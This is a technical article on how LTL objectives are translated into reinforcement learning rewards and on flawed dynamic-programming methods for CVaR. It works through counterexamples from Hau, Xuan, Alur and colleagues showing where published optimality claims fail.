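An LTL formula describes infinite sequences of labels. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), it uses the operators G ("globally", at every step from now on) and F ("finally", at some step from now on). Combined, FG g means that from some point on g always holds, while GF g means that g holds infinitely often. The formula

$$\varphi = (\mathsf{FG}\,g_0 \lor \mathsf{FG}\,g_1)\land \mathsf{G}\neg b$$

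requires an agent to settle for good in a place labelled g₀, or for good in a place labelled g₁, and never to enter a place labelled b.

Whether an agent can still satisfy φ depends on its past, since a single visit to b ruins everything. An automaton supplies the necessary memory. It reads the labels one at a time and changes its own state accordingly. For φ, two states are enough:

| State and label read | Next state | Pair 0 | Pair 1 |
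|---|---|---|---|
| safe, g₀ | safe | G₀ | B₁ |
| safe, g₁ | safe | B₀ | G₁ |
| safe, no label | safe | B₀ | B₁ |
| safe, b | trap | B₀ | B₁ |
| trap, anything | trap | B₀ | B₁ |

The last two columns turn this into a Rabin automaton. It accepts an infinite run if, for at least one pair (Bᵢ, Gᵢ), transitions in Bᵢ occur only finitely often and some transition in Gᵢ occurs infinitely often. Pair 0 stands for settling in g₀ and pair 1 for settling in g₁. An agent that alternates forever between g₀ and g₁ keeps making transitions in both B₀ and B₁, so the automaton rejects its run.

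The product of the MDP and the automaton is a new MDP whose states are pairs such as (cell, safe) or (cell, trap). Each action moves the agent as before and also updates the automaton's state. A learning algorithm can work on the product without knowing any transition probabilities, but it needs a reward.

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, defined a separate reward function for each Rabin pair i. It gives a reward of $R_+$ for a transition in Gᵢ, a penalty of $R_-$ for one in Bᵢ, and zero otherwise. They claimed to prove that the method finds a policy satisfying the formula with probability 1 whenever one exists. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, restate the claim with explicit quantifiers. The claim is that if such a policy exists, then there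 are a pair i, a discount factor γ\* < 1 and a penalty ratio R\* such that, for every γ between γ\* and 1 and every $R_-/R_+ \ge R^*$, any policy that maximises the discounted reward for pair i satisfies the formula with probability 1.

As γ approaches 1, maximising the discounted reward becomes equivalent to maximising the average reward per step, so a critic can work with averages.

### Four cells and two reward functions

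Hahn and colleagues refuted the claim with a grid of four cells. The agent starts at the top left. The top right cell is labeled g₀, the bottom left g₁ and the bottom right b. In each cell the agent can "rest", which leaves it where it is, or "go", which takes it to the other cell in the same row with probability p and to the other cell in the same column with probability 1 − p.

Satisfying φ is easy. The agent goes once, lands in g₀ or g₁, and rests there forever. This succeeds with certainty for every p.

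Now take the reward for pair 0, which pays only in g₀. If the first move lands the agent in g₁, resting there costs $R_-$ at every step, the worst reward available anywhere. The reward-maximising policy therefore goes again. With probability 1 − p it returns to the start and can try once more, and with probability p it moves along the bottom row into b. Let x be the probability that this policy ends up in g₀. Then

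$$x = p + (1-p)^2x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

For pair 1 the agent wants g₁. It gets there at once with probability 1 − p. If it lands in g₀ instead, it goes again, returning to the start with probability p and entering b with probability 1 − p. Hence

$$y = (1-p) + p^2y, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \frac{1-p}{1-p^2} = \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

At p = 1/2, both equal 2/3. Whichever pair the designer picks, the policy with the highest reward enters b one time in three, even though another policy never enters b. This value of p is the worst for the method, because for any other p one of the two pairs does better than 2/3.

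A higher penalty does not help. A policy that settles in g₀ with probability x has the average reward

$$xR_+ - (1-x)R_- = x(R_+ + R_-) - R_- ,$$

which increases with x for any penalty. With p = 1/2, $R_+$ = 1 and $R_-$ = 10, the policy that keeps trying for g₀ averages −2.67 per step, while "go once, then rest" averages −4.5. The penalty was meant to deter the agent from entering b, but it charges just as much for resting in g₁.

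One Rabin pair is enough for φ with a different automaton, although Hahn and colleagues describe the formula as needing two. This automaton works in rounds, waiting in each for a step outside g₀ and then for a step outside g₁. It puts the last step of each round into B, along with every step from a visit to b onwards, and puts all other steps into G. A run that settles in g₀ or g₁ completes only finitely many rounds, so the automaton accepts it. With this automaton, "go once, then rest" earns $R_+$ per step in the long run, and any policy that might reach b earns less. The method therefore works on this grid with one automaton for φ and fails with another. The grid still refutes the original claim, which covered both automata.

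### Frequent reward against certain satisfaction

The second counterexample uses the formula G¬b ∧ GF g, which requires the agent to avoid b and visit g infinitely often. One pair with an empty set B is enough, so there is no choice between pairs and no penalty to adjust. The agent earns a reward for each visit to g, provided it has never visited b.

Hahn and colleagues again use four cells, but a slightly different layout shows the same effect with less to keep track of. The agent starts by choosing between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action leads into an endless loop of two cells, the first unlabelled and the second labelled g. The risky action leads with probability p to a cell labelled g, where the agent stays forever, and with probability 1 − p to b.

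The safe action satisfies the formula with probability 1 and earns a reward every second step, for an average reward of 1/2 per step. The risky action satisfies the formula only with probability p, but its expected average reward is p. In this layout, as in theirs, the reward-maximising policy chooses the risky action whenever p exceeds 1/2. At p = 0.9, it averages 0.9 instead of 0.5 but violates the specification one time in ten.

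Discounting does not change this. With a discount factor γ, the safe action is worth γ²/(1 − γ²) and the risky one pγ/(1 − γ). The risky action is better if p > γ/(1 + γ), and this threshold is below 1/2 for every γ. If the safe loop is ten cells long with only one g, the average reward for the safe action falls to 0.1, and the agent chooses the risky action for any p above 0.1.

### How to find such environments

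Each environment uses a difference that affects the reward but not whether the formula is satisfied. The formula φ does not distinguish between settling in g₀ and settling in g₁, but the reward for a single pair does, so Hahn and colleagues let chance decide which of the two the agent reaches. The reward also counts every visit, although "infinitely often" does not specify a rate.

Once a critic has found such a quantity, two actions are enough to build a counterexample. The certain action yields a low amount r of whatever the reward counts, and the risky action yields a high amount R if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Any success probability between r/R and 1 then gives a counterexample. In the loop example, r = 1/2 and R = 1. Keeping everything else deterministic lets a reader check the result by hand.

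Sadigh and colleagues had also reported reasonable controllers in a traffic case study, and neither counterexample contradicts that.

### Making the number of visits irrelevant

Hahn and colleagues' repair starts with a Büchi automaton, which has a single set of accepting transitions and accepts a run if at least one of them occurs infinitely often. There are no pairs to choose from and no penalties. However, a deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express "eventually settle in g₀". It would have to make an accepting transition after a long enough stay in g₀. An agent could then step outside, return until the next accepting transition, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept this run although the agent never settles.

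A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids this problem by guessing. At some point it may guess that only g₀, or only g₁, will occur from then on. After that it is deterministic, and it rejects if any step falls outside the guessed label. In the product, the guess becomes an extra action for the agent. On the grid, the agent can move first, see where it has landed and then choose the matching label, whereas with Rabin rewards the designer had to choose between g₀ and g₁ before the first move.

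Some guessing automata are unsuitable. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2022) gives an example of an automaton that accepts every possible sequence, so any agent satisfies the specification with certainty, yet the success probability in the product is 0. This happens because the automaton must guess before the next random outcome is known. An automaton is "good for MDPs" if the two probabilities agree in every MDP, and the limit-deterministic automata used in the repair have this property.

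A Büchi automaton alone does not solve the second problem. In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) report that a later method combining such automata with a constant reward and a constant discount factor was also flawed. The loop example shows why, since its automaton is already a Büchi automaton and a constant reward still makes the return depend on the number of visits.

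To stop counting accepting transitions, Hahn and colleagues add a new final state t to the product. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, for some ζ between 0 and 1, and continues as usual with probability ζ. The agent's only objective is to reach t. A run that would make infinitely many accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1, whether it makes them at every step or once every thousand steps. In the loop example, the safe action now scores 1 and the risky action scores p.

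A run that makes exactly k accepting transitions violates the formula but still reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ. A policy's score can therefore be higher than its true probability of satisfying the formula. Hahn and colleagues show that the excess is at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the agent enters a region it never leaves. So every finite MDP has a threshold such that, for any ζ above it, the best-scoring policy is also the most likely to satisfy the formula.

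The threshold depends on the MDP, and no single value of ζ works for all of them. Suppose one action leads through 20 accepting transitions into a dead end, while another satisfies the formula with probability 1/2 and otherwise makes no accepting transitions. With ζ = 0.95, the first action scores 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, so the agent chooses it. It chooses the correct action only if ζ exceeds 0.966. With 200 accepting transitions before the dead end, ζ has to exceed 0.9965.

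If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, every value of ζ works in theory, because only such policies score exactly 1. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a 41-state model they call "deferred". Action a leads through a chain of accepting transitions into a region that has none. Action b leads through a chain without accepting transitions into a region where the agent satisfies the formula forever. The table gives the score of action a for a chain of 20 accepting transitions; action b always scores 1.

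| ζ | Score of the wrong action |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999999 |
| 0.7 | 0.9992 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 |

The theorem is correct for exact maximisation, but a learning algorithm that estimates these scores from samples cannot distinguish 0.999999 from 1. With 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each, Q-learning gave the two actions equal scores at low values of ζ. The tool, Mungojerrie, then chose between them at random, and the resulting policy satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. As ζ increased, this probability jumped from 0.5 to 1.

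### Discounting only where the agent earns something

Setting ζ very high causes another problem. With ζ = 0.9999 an agent makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches t and learns that it has done well. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, therefore pay a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, including the one that ends the run. The expected total is the probability of reaching t divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of the policies does not change, but the feedback comes sooner. (The wording of their theorem multiplies by 1 − ζ instead of dividing, but the formula beneath it is right.)

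The same scheme works without the extra state t. The paper's rule is to "discount whenever you have earned a reward", so the first accepting transition earns 1, the second ζ, the third ζ², and so on. Steps without a reward cause no discounting.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a related scheme with two discount factors. An accepting state pays 1 − γ_B and discounts everything later by γ_B. All other states pay nothing and discount by γ, which is larger than γ_B. If γ = 1, a run that visits accepting states forever earns

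$$(1-\gamma_B)(1+\gamma_B+\gamma_B^2+\dots) = 1 ,$$

no matter how long it takes between visits.

If γ is below 1, waiting again reduces the return. In the loop example, the state labelled g in the safe loop is worth (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_Bγ), and the agent takes the risky action if p exceeds γ times this value. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.995, this threshold is 0.67, so an agent facing p = 0.9 still takes the risky action. With γ = 0.9999, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the agent chooses correctly. γ therefore has to be much closer to 1 than γ_B is, even when both are close to 1.

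A later version of this scheme uses a Rabin automaton instead. For formulas that need only one Rabin pair, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) adds a third discount factor. States that the agent must eventually stop visiting give no reward and discount later rewards most heavily, so an agent that keeps returning to them can expect little reward.

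### An equation with too many solutions

Several later papers allow γ to be exactly 1. Xuan and colleagues used a three-state example to show how this can go wrong. In state s₁ the agent chooses between action α, which leads to s₂, and action β, which leads to s₃. The agent can never leave s₂ or s₃, and only s₂ is accepting.

Algorithms such as Q-learning do not add up rewards over infinite runs. They look for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state equals its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Here it gives

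$$V(s_2) = 1-\gamma_B+\gamma_B V(s_2), \qquad V(s_3) = V(s_3).$$

The first equation has the single solution V(s₂) = 1, while the second holds for any value of V(s₃). The correct value is 0, because the agent never earns any reward in s₃, but V(s₃) = 2 also solves the equation and makes β look like the better action.

Whether this does harm depends on the starting values. An algorithm that starts with V(s₃) = 0 keeps this value and chooses correctly. One that starts with optimistic values, a common way to encourage exploration, may begin with V(s₃) = 2 and will never correct it, because each visit to s₃ leaves the estimate unchanged. With γ = 0.99, each full update would lower the estimate by 1%, so it would approach 0.

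Xuan and colleagues prove that the correct values are the only solution if γ < 1, or if γ = 1 and the value is set to 0 in every region that contains no accepting state and that the agent cannot leave under its policy. A learner in an unknown environment does not know in advance where these regions are. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) points out that setting γ = 1 also leaves some updates undiscounted, and discounting is the usual reason errors shrink from one update to the next.

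The reward scheme is still sound in this example, since the policy with the highest expected return is the right one when γ = 1 and γ_B is close enough to 1. The error arises in the step from the return to the equation that the algorithm solves, so checking the reward alone would not have revealed it.

### What no translation can do

Every discounted repair so far has a parameter whose safe range depends on unknown transition probabilities. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is unavoidable for ordinary discounted rewards. A translation that avoided it would have to construct a reward from the states, actions, labels and formula alone, such that every reward-maximising policy is also optimal for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. The reward may come from a reward machine, an automaton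 whose state helps determine the reward at each step.

No such translation to discounted rewards exists, even for the simple goal "eventually reach g". The quantity that the formula ignores is now time. Suppose one action reaches g at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a dead end. The other leads to a waiting room, from which the agent moves on to g with probability q at each step, so it arrives with certainty in the end. If the agent earns 1 on arrival, the quick action is worth 0.9 and the waiting room

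$$\frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma(1-q)} .$$

With q = 0.01, this is 0.50 for γ = 0.99, so the agent gambles, and 0.91 for γ = 0.999, so the agent waits. But the designer has to fix γ without knowing q, and if q is 0.001, the value for γ = 0.999 is again 0.50.

The proof extends this to every discounted reward. If q were 0, the waiting room would never lead to g, so a guaranteed quick success must earn a higher return than waiting, by some margin. Because of discounting, almost all of the return comes from the first t steps, for some t. If q is positive but tiny, an agent that waits almost certainly spends those t steps in the waiting room, just as it would if q were 0, so the ranking stays the same. If the quick action's success probability is then lowered to slightly less than 1, that action still earns the higher return, but waiting is now more likely to satisfy the formula. The argument also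 covers rewards that depend on the agent's entire history. Alur and colleagues note that it carries over to safety specifications such as "always avoid b".

The repair with the extra state t is consistent with this theorem because it changes the MDP and gives the learner a goal to reach with no discount for waiting.

Average rewards can handle these two goals. If the machine gives a reward of 1 per step from the first visit to g onwards, every policy's average reward equals its probability of reaching g, however long that takes. For "always avoid b", the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the first visit to b.

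Changing the automaton fixed the Rabin reward on the four-cell grid, but Alur and colleagues show that for "g infinitely often", no reward machine that reads only the labels works in every MDP. For example, a machine could give a reward of 1 per step as long as the last visit to g was at most ten steps ago. This fixes the loop example, since both actions now yield 1 per step when they succeed. But if the safe loop has 1,000 cells and only one g, its average falls to 0.011, and the agent prefers a risky action with p = 0.9. Any machine has finitely many states, so there is always a loop long enough to make it fail.

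Alur and colleagues left open whether a translation to average rewards can work if the machine is allowed to depend on the states and actions of the particular MDP.

### Paying for commitment

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that a reward machine can translate these objectives into average rewards so that any policy optimal for the reward is also optimal for the objective, but that the machine needs memory. Suppose a car can stay where it is or drive to a petrol station and back, and its task is to visit the station exactly once. A successful car stays put for all but two steps, so its long-run average reward is the same as that of a car that never moves. A reward that depends only on the present transition therefore cannot distinguish success from failure, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. This reverses the earlier examples,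 because the formula depends on the number of visits, which the reward ignores.

The translation rewards the agent for committing to a way of satisfying the formula. Its reward machine tracks the state of the automaton and records every transition the agent has made. It uses this record to find regions of the product where the agent could stay forever and satisfy the formula by following one designated action in each state. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in such a region. If it departs from the designated action, it receives nothing until it discovers a transition not yet on record.

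Another small counterexample shows why the designated actions are needed. Suppose the agent can stay in s₀ or move back and forth between s₀ and s₁, and has to visit s₁ infinitely often. The two states form a region in which the agent can satisfy the formula, so one might give it a reward of 1 per step for remaining inside. It could then collect the full reward by staying in s₀ forever.

With this machine, a policy's average reward is never above its probability of satisfying the formula, and for every policy, some policy has an average reward of at least that probability. A policy within 0.01 of the highest reward is therefore within 0.01 of the highest probability. On the four-cell grid, "go once, then rest" earns an average of 1 at p = 1/2, and a policy that insists on g₀ earns 2/3. In the loop example, the safe action earns 1 and the risky one p, whatever the loop's length. The impossibility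 result for label-reading machines does not apply because this machine also reads the states and actions.

The drawback is that the machine can be very large. Even with four cells, two actions and a two-state automaton, the product has 64 conceivable transitions, so there are up to 2⁶⁴ possible records. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough.

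The learning guarantee is also weak. The paper's algorithm solves a sequence of discounted problems. The k-th problem has discount factor 1 − 1/k, permitted error 1/k and failure probability 1/k². These failure probabilities add up to about 1.64, so only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy is optimal. Nobody can tell when that round has come, and no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance.

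According to Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, methods with guarantees are still hard to use in practice because it is unclear how to choose their key parameters and they need too many samples. Theorists have meanwhile gone back to the simplest goal, reaching a target. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) is about guaranteeing optimality in the limit for that goal alone. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (October 2026) also narrows the class of environments. An MEC, or maximal end component, is a largest possible region in which an agent can keep moving around forever. The state s₃ in Xuan and colleagues' example is such a region, and it is where the equation without discounting no longer had a unique solution.

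## Finding the invalid step in a proof: planning for the worst cases

In the three-state example by Xuan and colleagues, the reward was sound but the algorithm solved an incorrect equation. A widely used method for risk-averse planning has the same kind of error. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) presented what they believed to be the first algorithm to find globally optimal policies for the conditional value at risk (CVaR) in non-trivial MDPs. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) found an error in a single step of the argument and refuted the claim with a one-step MDP.

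### The average over the worst cases

Suppose a policy has five equally likely returns: −100, 0, 50, 80 and 100. Its CVaR at level α = 0.2, the average over the worst fifth of cases, is −100, and at α = 0.4 it is the average of −100 and 0, which is −50. At α = 0.5 the worst half contains the two lowest returns and half of the third, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.5} = \frac{0.2\times(-100)+0.2\times 0+0.1\times 50}{0.5} = -30 .$$

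At α = 1 CVaR is the ordinary average, 26.

In an equivalent definition, an opponent may change the probabilities of the outcomes, but may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α. At α = 0.5 the opponent can double the probabilities of −100 and 0 to 0.4 each, which leaves 0.2 for the return of 50. The new average is again −30.

Planners who care about safety like CVaR because it depends on how bad the bad cases are. Value at risk (VaR), a common alternative, is a quantile. At α = 0.5 it is the median, which is 50 in this example. If the worst return drops from −100 to −1,000, VaR stays at 50, while CVaR drops from −30 to −390. According to Hau and colleagues, banking regulators have adopted measures like CVaR as a gold standard, and researchers have applied risk-averse reinforcement learning to self-driving cars, HIV treatment and the timing of liver transplants.

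Chow and colleagues added another reason to use CVaR. They proved that CVaR at level α equals the expected result under the worst errors in the transition probabilities that together multiply the probability of any run by at most 1/α. A policy with a good CVaR at α = 0.05 therefore still has a good expected result if the model makes some disastrous run look 20 times less likely than it is. The 1/α limit applies to the whole run, so the largest error cannot occur at every step.

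### Why the risk level has to change along the way

Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of a problem and replaces each later state with a single number, its value. This is correct for averages because the average of the averages is the overall average. The principle behind the usual Bellman equations fails for CVaR (*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*, 2023).

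To see why, suppose a coin toss puts the agent in state s₁ or state s₂. In s₂ it always gets 10. In s₁ its policy gets −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. At α = 0.5, the CVaR within s₁ is (0.4 × (−50) + 0.1 × 100) / 0.5 = −20, the CVaR within s₂ is 10, and their average is −5. But the worst half of all cases consists of the return −50, with probability 0.2, and part of the return 10, with probability 0.3. The correct CVaR is

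$$\frac{0.2\times(-50)+0.3\times 10}{0.5} = -14 .$$

State s₁ contributes the worst 40% of its outcomes, and s₂ contributes the worst 60%. The calculation with −5 is wrong because it uses the worst half of each state's outcomes.

A correct decomposition has to find these proportions. Let $p_s$ be the probability of state s, let $w_s$ be the share of the worst cases that comes from s, and write $C_s^{\pi}(y)$ for the CVaR at level y of the return from s under the policy π. Then

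$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\pi} \;=\; \min_{w}\ \sum_s w_s\, C_s^{\pi}\!\left(\frac{\alpha w_s}{p_s}\right),$$

where the shares add up to 1 and no risk level $\alpha w_s/p_s$ exceeds 1. In the example, the minimum is at shares of 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 10 gives −14 as it should. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler proved this decomposition for a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues give a short independent proof. Nobody disputes it.

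The formula needs the CVaR of each later state at many different risk levels, so Chow and colleagues added the current risk level to the state. Their algorithm keeps a value for every pair of state and risk level, and the minimisation determines the new risk level each time the agent moves to another state. Risk levels lie between 0 and 1, so a program can store values on a grid and interpolate between them. A single table was also supposed to contain the optimal policy for every initial risk level.

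### The exchange of maximum and minimum

To optimise rather than evaluate, the method has to maximise over policies. The correct expression is on the left below, and the one that the method computes is on the right:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{w}\sum_s w_s\,C_s^{\pi}\!\left(\frac{\alpha w_s}{p_s}\right)\ \overset{?}{=}\ \min_{w}\sum_s w_s\,\max_{a}\,C_s^{a}\!\left(\frac{\alpha w_s}{p_s}\right).$$

On the left, the policy is fixed before the minimisation finds the allocation of shares that is worst for it. On the right, the policy is chosen after the allocation, so it can take a different action for each one. No real agent can do this, because the allocation is only used to compute the CVaR, and the agent can't observe in s₁ which allocation applies. It has to choose some action there, and which cases make up the worst half depends on that action.

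The side that moves last has the advantage, so the right-hand expression is never smaller than the left-hand one. If the method errs, it reports a better worst-case average than any policy can achieve, and an error in that direction is dangerous for a safety claim.

The exchange is easy to overlook in the Bellman equation of Chow and colleagues. (They work with costs instead of rewards, so the maximum and the minimum trade places.) The equation correctly keeps the current action outside the optimisation over allocations. But the later actions are hidden in the stored values, each of which already assumes the best action for its own risk level.

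Exchanging a maximum and a minimum is often valid. In a two-player game with finitely many moves, for example, the order does not matter if both players may randomise. That result requires the payoff of a mixed strategy to be the average of the payoffs of its parts. CVaR lacks this property, because a mixture of two actions is a new lottery with its own worst half. The mixture's CVaR is never above the average of the two original values and may be below it, so randomising does not close the gap.

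### A one-step counterexample

Hau and colleagues use the coin toss between s₁ and s₂ with α = 0.5. State s₂ has only one action, worth 10. In s₁ the agent can choose between a₁, the gamble from above (−50 with probability 0.4, otherwise 100), and a₂, which is always worth 0. With these numbers, the risk level in s₁ equals the share w that s₁ contributes to the worst half.

When the action is fixed, the sum in the decomposition is the larger of 10 − 60w and 90w − 50 for a₁, and 10 − 10w for a₂.

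| Share w from s₁ | Always a₁ | Always a₂ | Best action for this w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Minimum over all w | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The CVaR of a policy is the minimum of its column, so a₁ scores −14 and a₂ scores 0, which is the optimum. The method instead takes the larger entry in each row and then the minimum of those entries, which gives 4. No policy achieves this, because one that takes a₁ with probability q and a₂ otherwise scores −14q, which is at most 0.

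The last row arises because the method switches actions whenever the allocation would be bad for the current one. The worst allocation for a₂ is w = 1, which takes the whole worst half from s₁, but there the method assumes that the agent plays a₁, which is worth 40 on average. The worst allocation for a₁ is w = 0.4, and there the method assumes a₂.

A finer grid does not help, because the 4 in the table comes from an exact minimisation over all allocations. A program that allows only multiples of 0.5 for w finds a minimum of 5. With multiples of 0.2 it finds 4, and no finer grid gives a lower result. The convergence argument of Chow and colleagues doesn't help either. They show that each update shrinks the distance between two value functions by at least the discount factor γ, so the updates converge to a single solution, but that solution solves a different problem.

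This example refutes the claim about the optimal value, but the method may still choose the right action. At risk level 0.6, both actions have a CVaR of 0 within s₁, and a program that breaks the tie in favour of a₂ returns the best policy with a false value.

### When the chosen action is wrong as well

In an appendix, Hau and colleagues therefore construct a case in which breaking the tie differently would not help. The agent again starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and s₂ is always worth 200. In s₁, the agent has three actions. Action a₂ gives 0, and action a₃ gives −100 or 400 with equal probability. Their reported results imply that action a₁ gives −600 with probability 0.25 and 600 otherwise.

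With α = 0.5, the method finds its minimum at w = 0.5. At that risk level, a₁ and a₂ both have a CVaR of 0 within s₁, while a₃ has a CVaR of −100. The method therefore chooses a₁ or a₂ and predicts a CVaR of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100.

If the method chooses a₂, the worst half of all cases is the half in which the agent starts in s₁, and the CVaR is 0. If it chooses a₁, the worst half consists of the loss of 600, with probability 0.125, and the return of 200, with probability 0.375. The CVaR is (−75 + 75) / 0.5, which is also 0. With a₃, which the method discarded, the worst half consists of −100 and 200 in equal parts, so the CVaR is 50. The method therefore predicts a CVaR of 100 but achieves 0, while a₃ would have achieved 50.

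Action a₃ is the only optimal choice for every α between 0.375 and 0.6875, but the method never takes it at any level. Hau and colleagues can make the loss from the wrong choice as large as they like by raising the stakes of a₁. They can also produce the failure at any α strictly between 0 and 1 by adjusting the stakes or the starting-state probabilities.

### How the error spread

Chow and colleagues presented their method at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2015, and Hau and colleagues trace its use in later work. Chapman and coauthors (2019), Jin and coauthors (2019), and Ding and Feinberg (2022) used the result unchanged to propose their own dynamic programs. Jin and coauthors used theirs to plan the motion of automated vehicles among human drivers. Stanko and Macek built a faster version in 2019 and claimed that it was optimal. In 2021, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes extended the method,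 without a proof, to agents that are unsure of the transition probabilities. The counterexample invalidates the optimality claim or conjecture in each case, but it doesn't show that any vehicle planned a dangerous route. Chapman and coauthors had hinted at the problem in 2019 and 2022.

Hau and colleagues suspect that the error survived because the decomposition works for policy evaluation. In the one-step example, the program and a simulation both give −14 for "always a₁" and 0 for "always a₂". The usual numerical checks also pass, since the values converge and finer grids agree with coarser ones. A more revealing test would simulate the policy that the optimiser returns and compare the result with the optimiser's prediction. In the appendix case, the simulation would give 0, while the optimiser predicts 100.

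Hau and colleagues thank Yinlam Chow, the first author of the paper they refute, for comments that inspired the topic and results of their own paper.

In 2022, Ni and Lai proposed a similar decomposition for the entropic value at risk (EVaR). For this measure, the imaginary opponent may choose any probabilities whose relative entropy to the original ones, a measure of how far apart the two are, is at most −log α. Hau and colleagues refute the decomposition with an MDP that has only one action, so it fails even at evaluation. The agent starts in one of two equally likely states, worth 1 and 0, and α = 0.75. Within the entropy limit, the opponent can lower the good state's probability to about 0.14, so EVaR is about 0.14. But the decomposition requires risk levels of at most 1, which prevents the opponent from multiplying any probability by more than 1/0.75. The good state's probability then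 cannot fall below 1/3, so the formula gives 0.33. Hau and colleagues prove a correct formula for evaluating EVaR, but it too fails at optimisation.

VaR is the exception because its decomposition takes a maximum over allocations instead of a minimum, and swapping two maxima doesn't change the result. Li, Zhong and Brandeau published nearly the same method in 2022 but misidentified the quantile it computes. If a fair coin pays 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. They claimed to maximise the lowest such number, but their equations give the highest. For this coin, a cautious planner expecting the lowest median would get 1 instead of 0.

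### One state, one risk level, three actions

The counterexamples did not show exactly what goes wrong or whether it can be fixed. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) approaches the question through evaluation and shows that the decomposition is exact for policies whose actions don't depend on the risk level. When the actions do depend on it, as in the policies that Chow and colleagues' method returns, the computed value is an upper bound on the true CVaR and can exceed it.

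In the appendix case they analyse, suppose the table prescribes a₂ in s₁ at risk levels up to 0.5 and a₁ above that. From an initial level of 0.5, the computed risk level in s₁ is also 0.5, so the agent takes a₂. The true worst half then consists of all the cases in s₁, which corresponds to a risk level of 1 there, but at level 1 the table prescribes a₁. No risk level in s₁ is consistent with both the agent's action and the true worst cases, so the minimisation never includes the true worst case. Godbout and Durand prove that the computed value is correct exactly when some consistent assignment of risk levels exists.

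Some tables pass this test. If the table prescribes a₃ at levels of 0.5 and above and a₂ below, the computed value from an initial level of 0.5 and the true CVaR are both 50. The best policy for α = 0.5 is therefore available to the method, but the method rejects it in favor of another policy, for which it computes a false value of 100.

There is another reason why one table does not work for all initial risk levels. The next table gives the true CVaR of each action in the same MDP and the risk level that the correct decomposition assigns to s₁ under the best action.

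| Initial α | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Best action | Risk level in s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −200 | 0 | −100 | a₂ | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50 | a₃ | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 133 | 67 | 100 | a₁ | 0.5 |

Readers can check the last column by hand. At α = 0.75 with a₁, the worst three quarters consist of the loss of 600 (probability 0.125), all of the 200s (0.5) and part of the gains of 600 (0.125). Of these outcomes, those in s₁ have a total probability of 0.25, which is half the total probability of s₁.

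A policy that depends only on the state and the current risk level receives the same input in all three rows, but would have to take a different action in each. Godbout and Durand conclude that no single policy of this kind can be optimal for every initial level, whichever algorithm computes it. This goes further than the refutation by Hau and colleagues because it concerns what such a policy can represent, not only how the method searches for one. It does not rule out a separate policy for each initial level, and Godbout and Durand recommend training policies for specific risk levels instead of a universal one.

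They leave open whether, for a given initial level, every policy has a counterpart whose computed value is correct. They also do not know how to recognise an overestimate without evaluating the policy separately.

### Keeping track of the accumulated reward

Methods that record how much reward the agent has collected so far do not have this problem. They use another formula for the same quantity:

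$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{z}\Big(z-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(z-X,\,0)\big]\Big).$$

Here z is a target, and the formula subtracts from it the expected shortfall below z, divided by α. In the one-step example with z = 10, action a₁ falls short by 60 with probability 0.2, so it scores 10 − 12/0.5 = −14. Action a₂ falls short by 10 with probability 0.5, so it scores 10 − 5/0.5 = 0. No other target gives either action a higher score, so the method correctly chooses a₂, with a CVaR of 0.

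The planner maximises over both the target and the policy, so the order of the two maximisations again does not matter. For a fixed target, this leaves an ordinary expected-value problem, as long as the state includes the reward collected so far. Hau and colleagues confirm that their results do not affect methods of this kind, including those of Bäuerle and Ott (2011), Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), and Chow and colleagues (2018).

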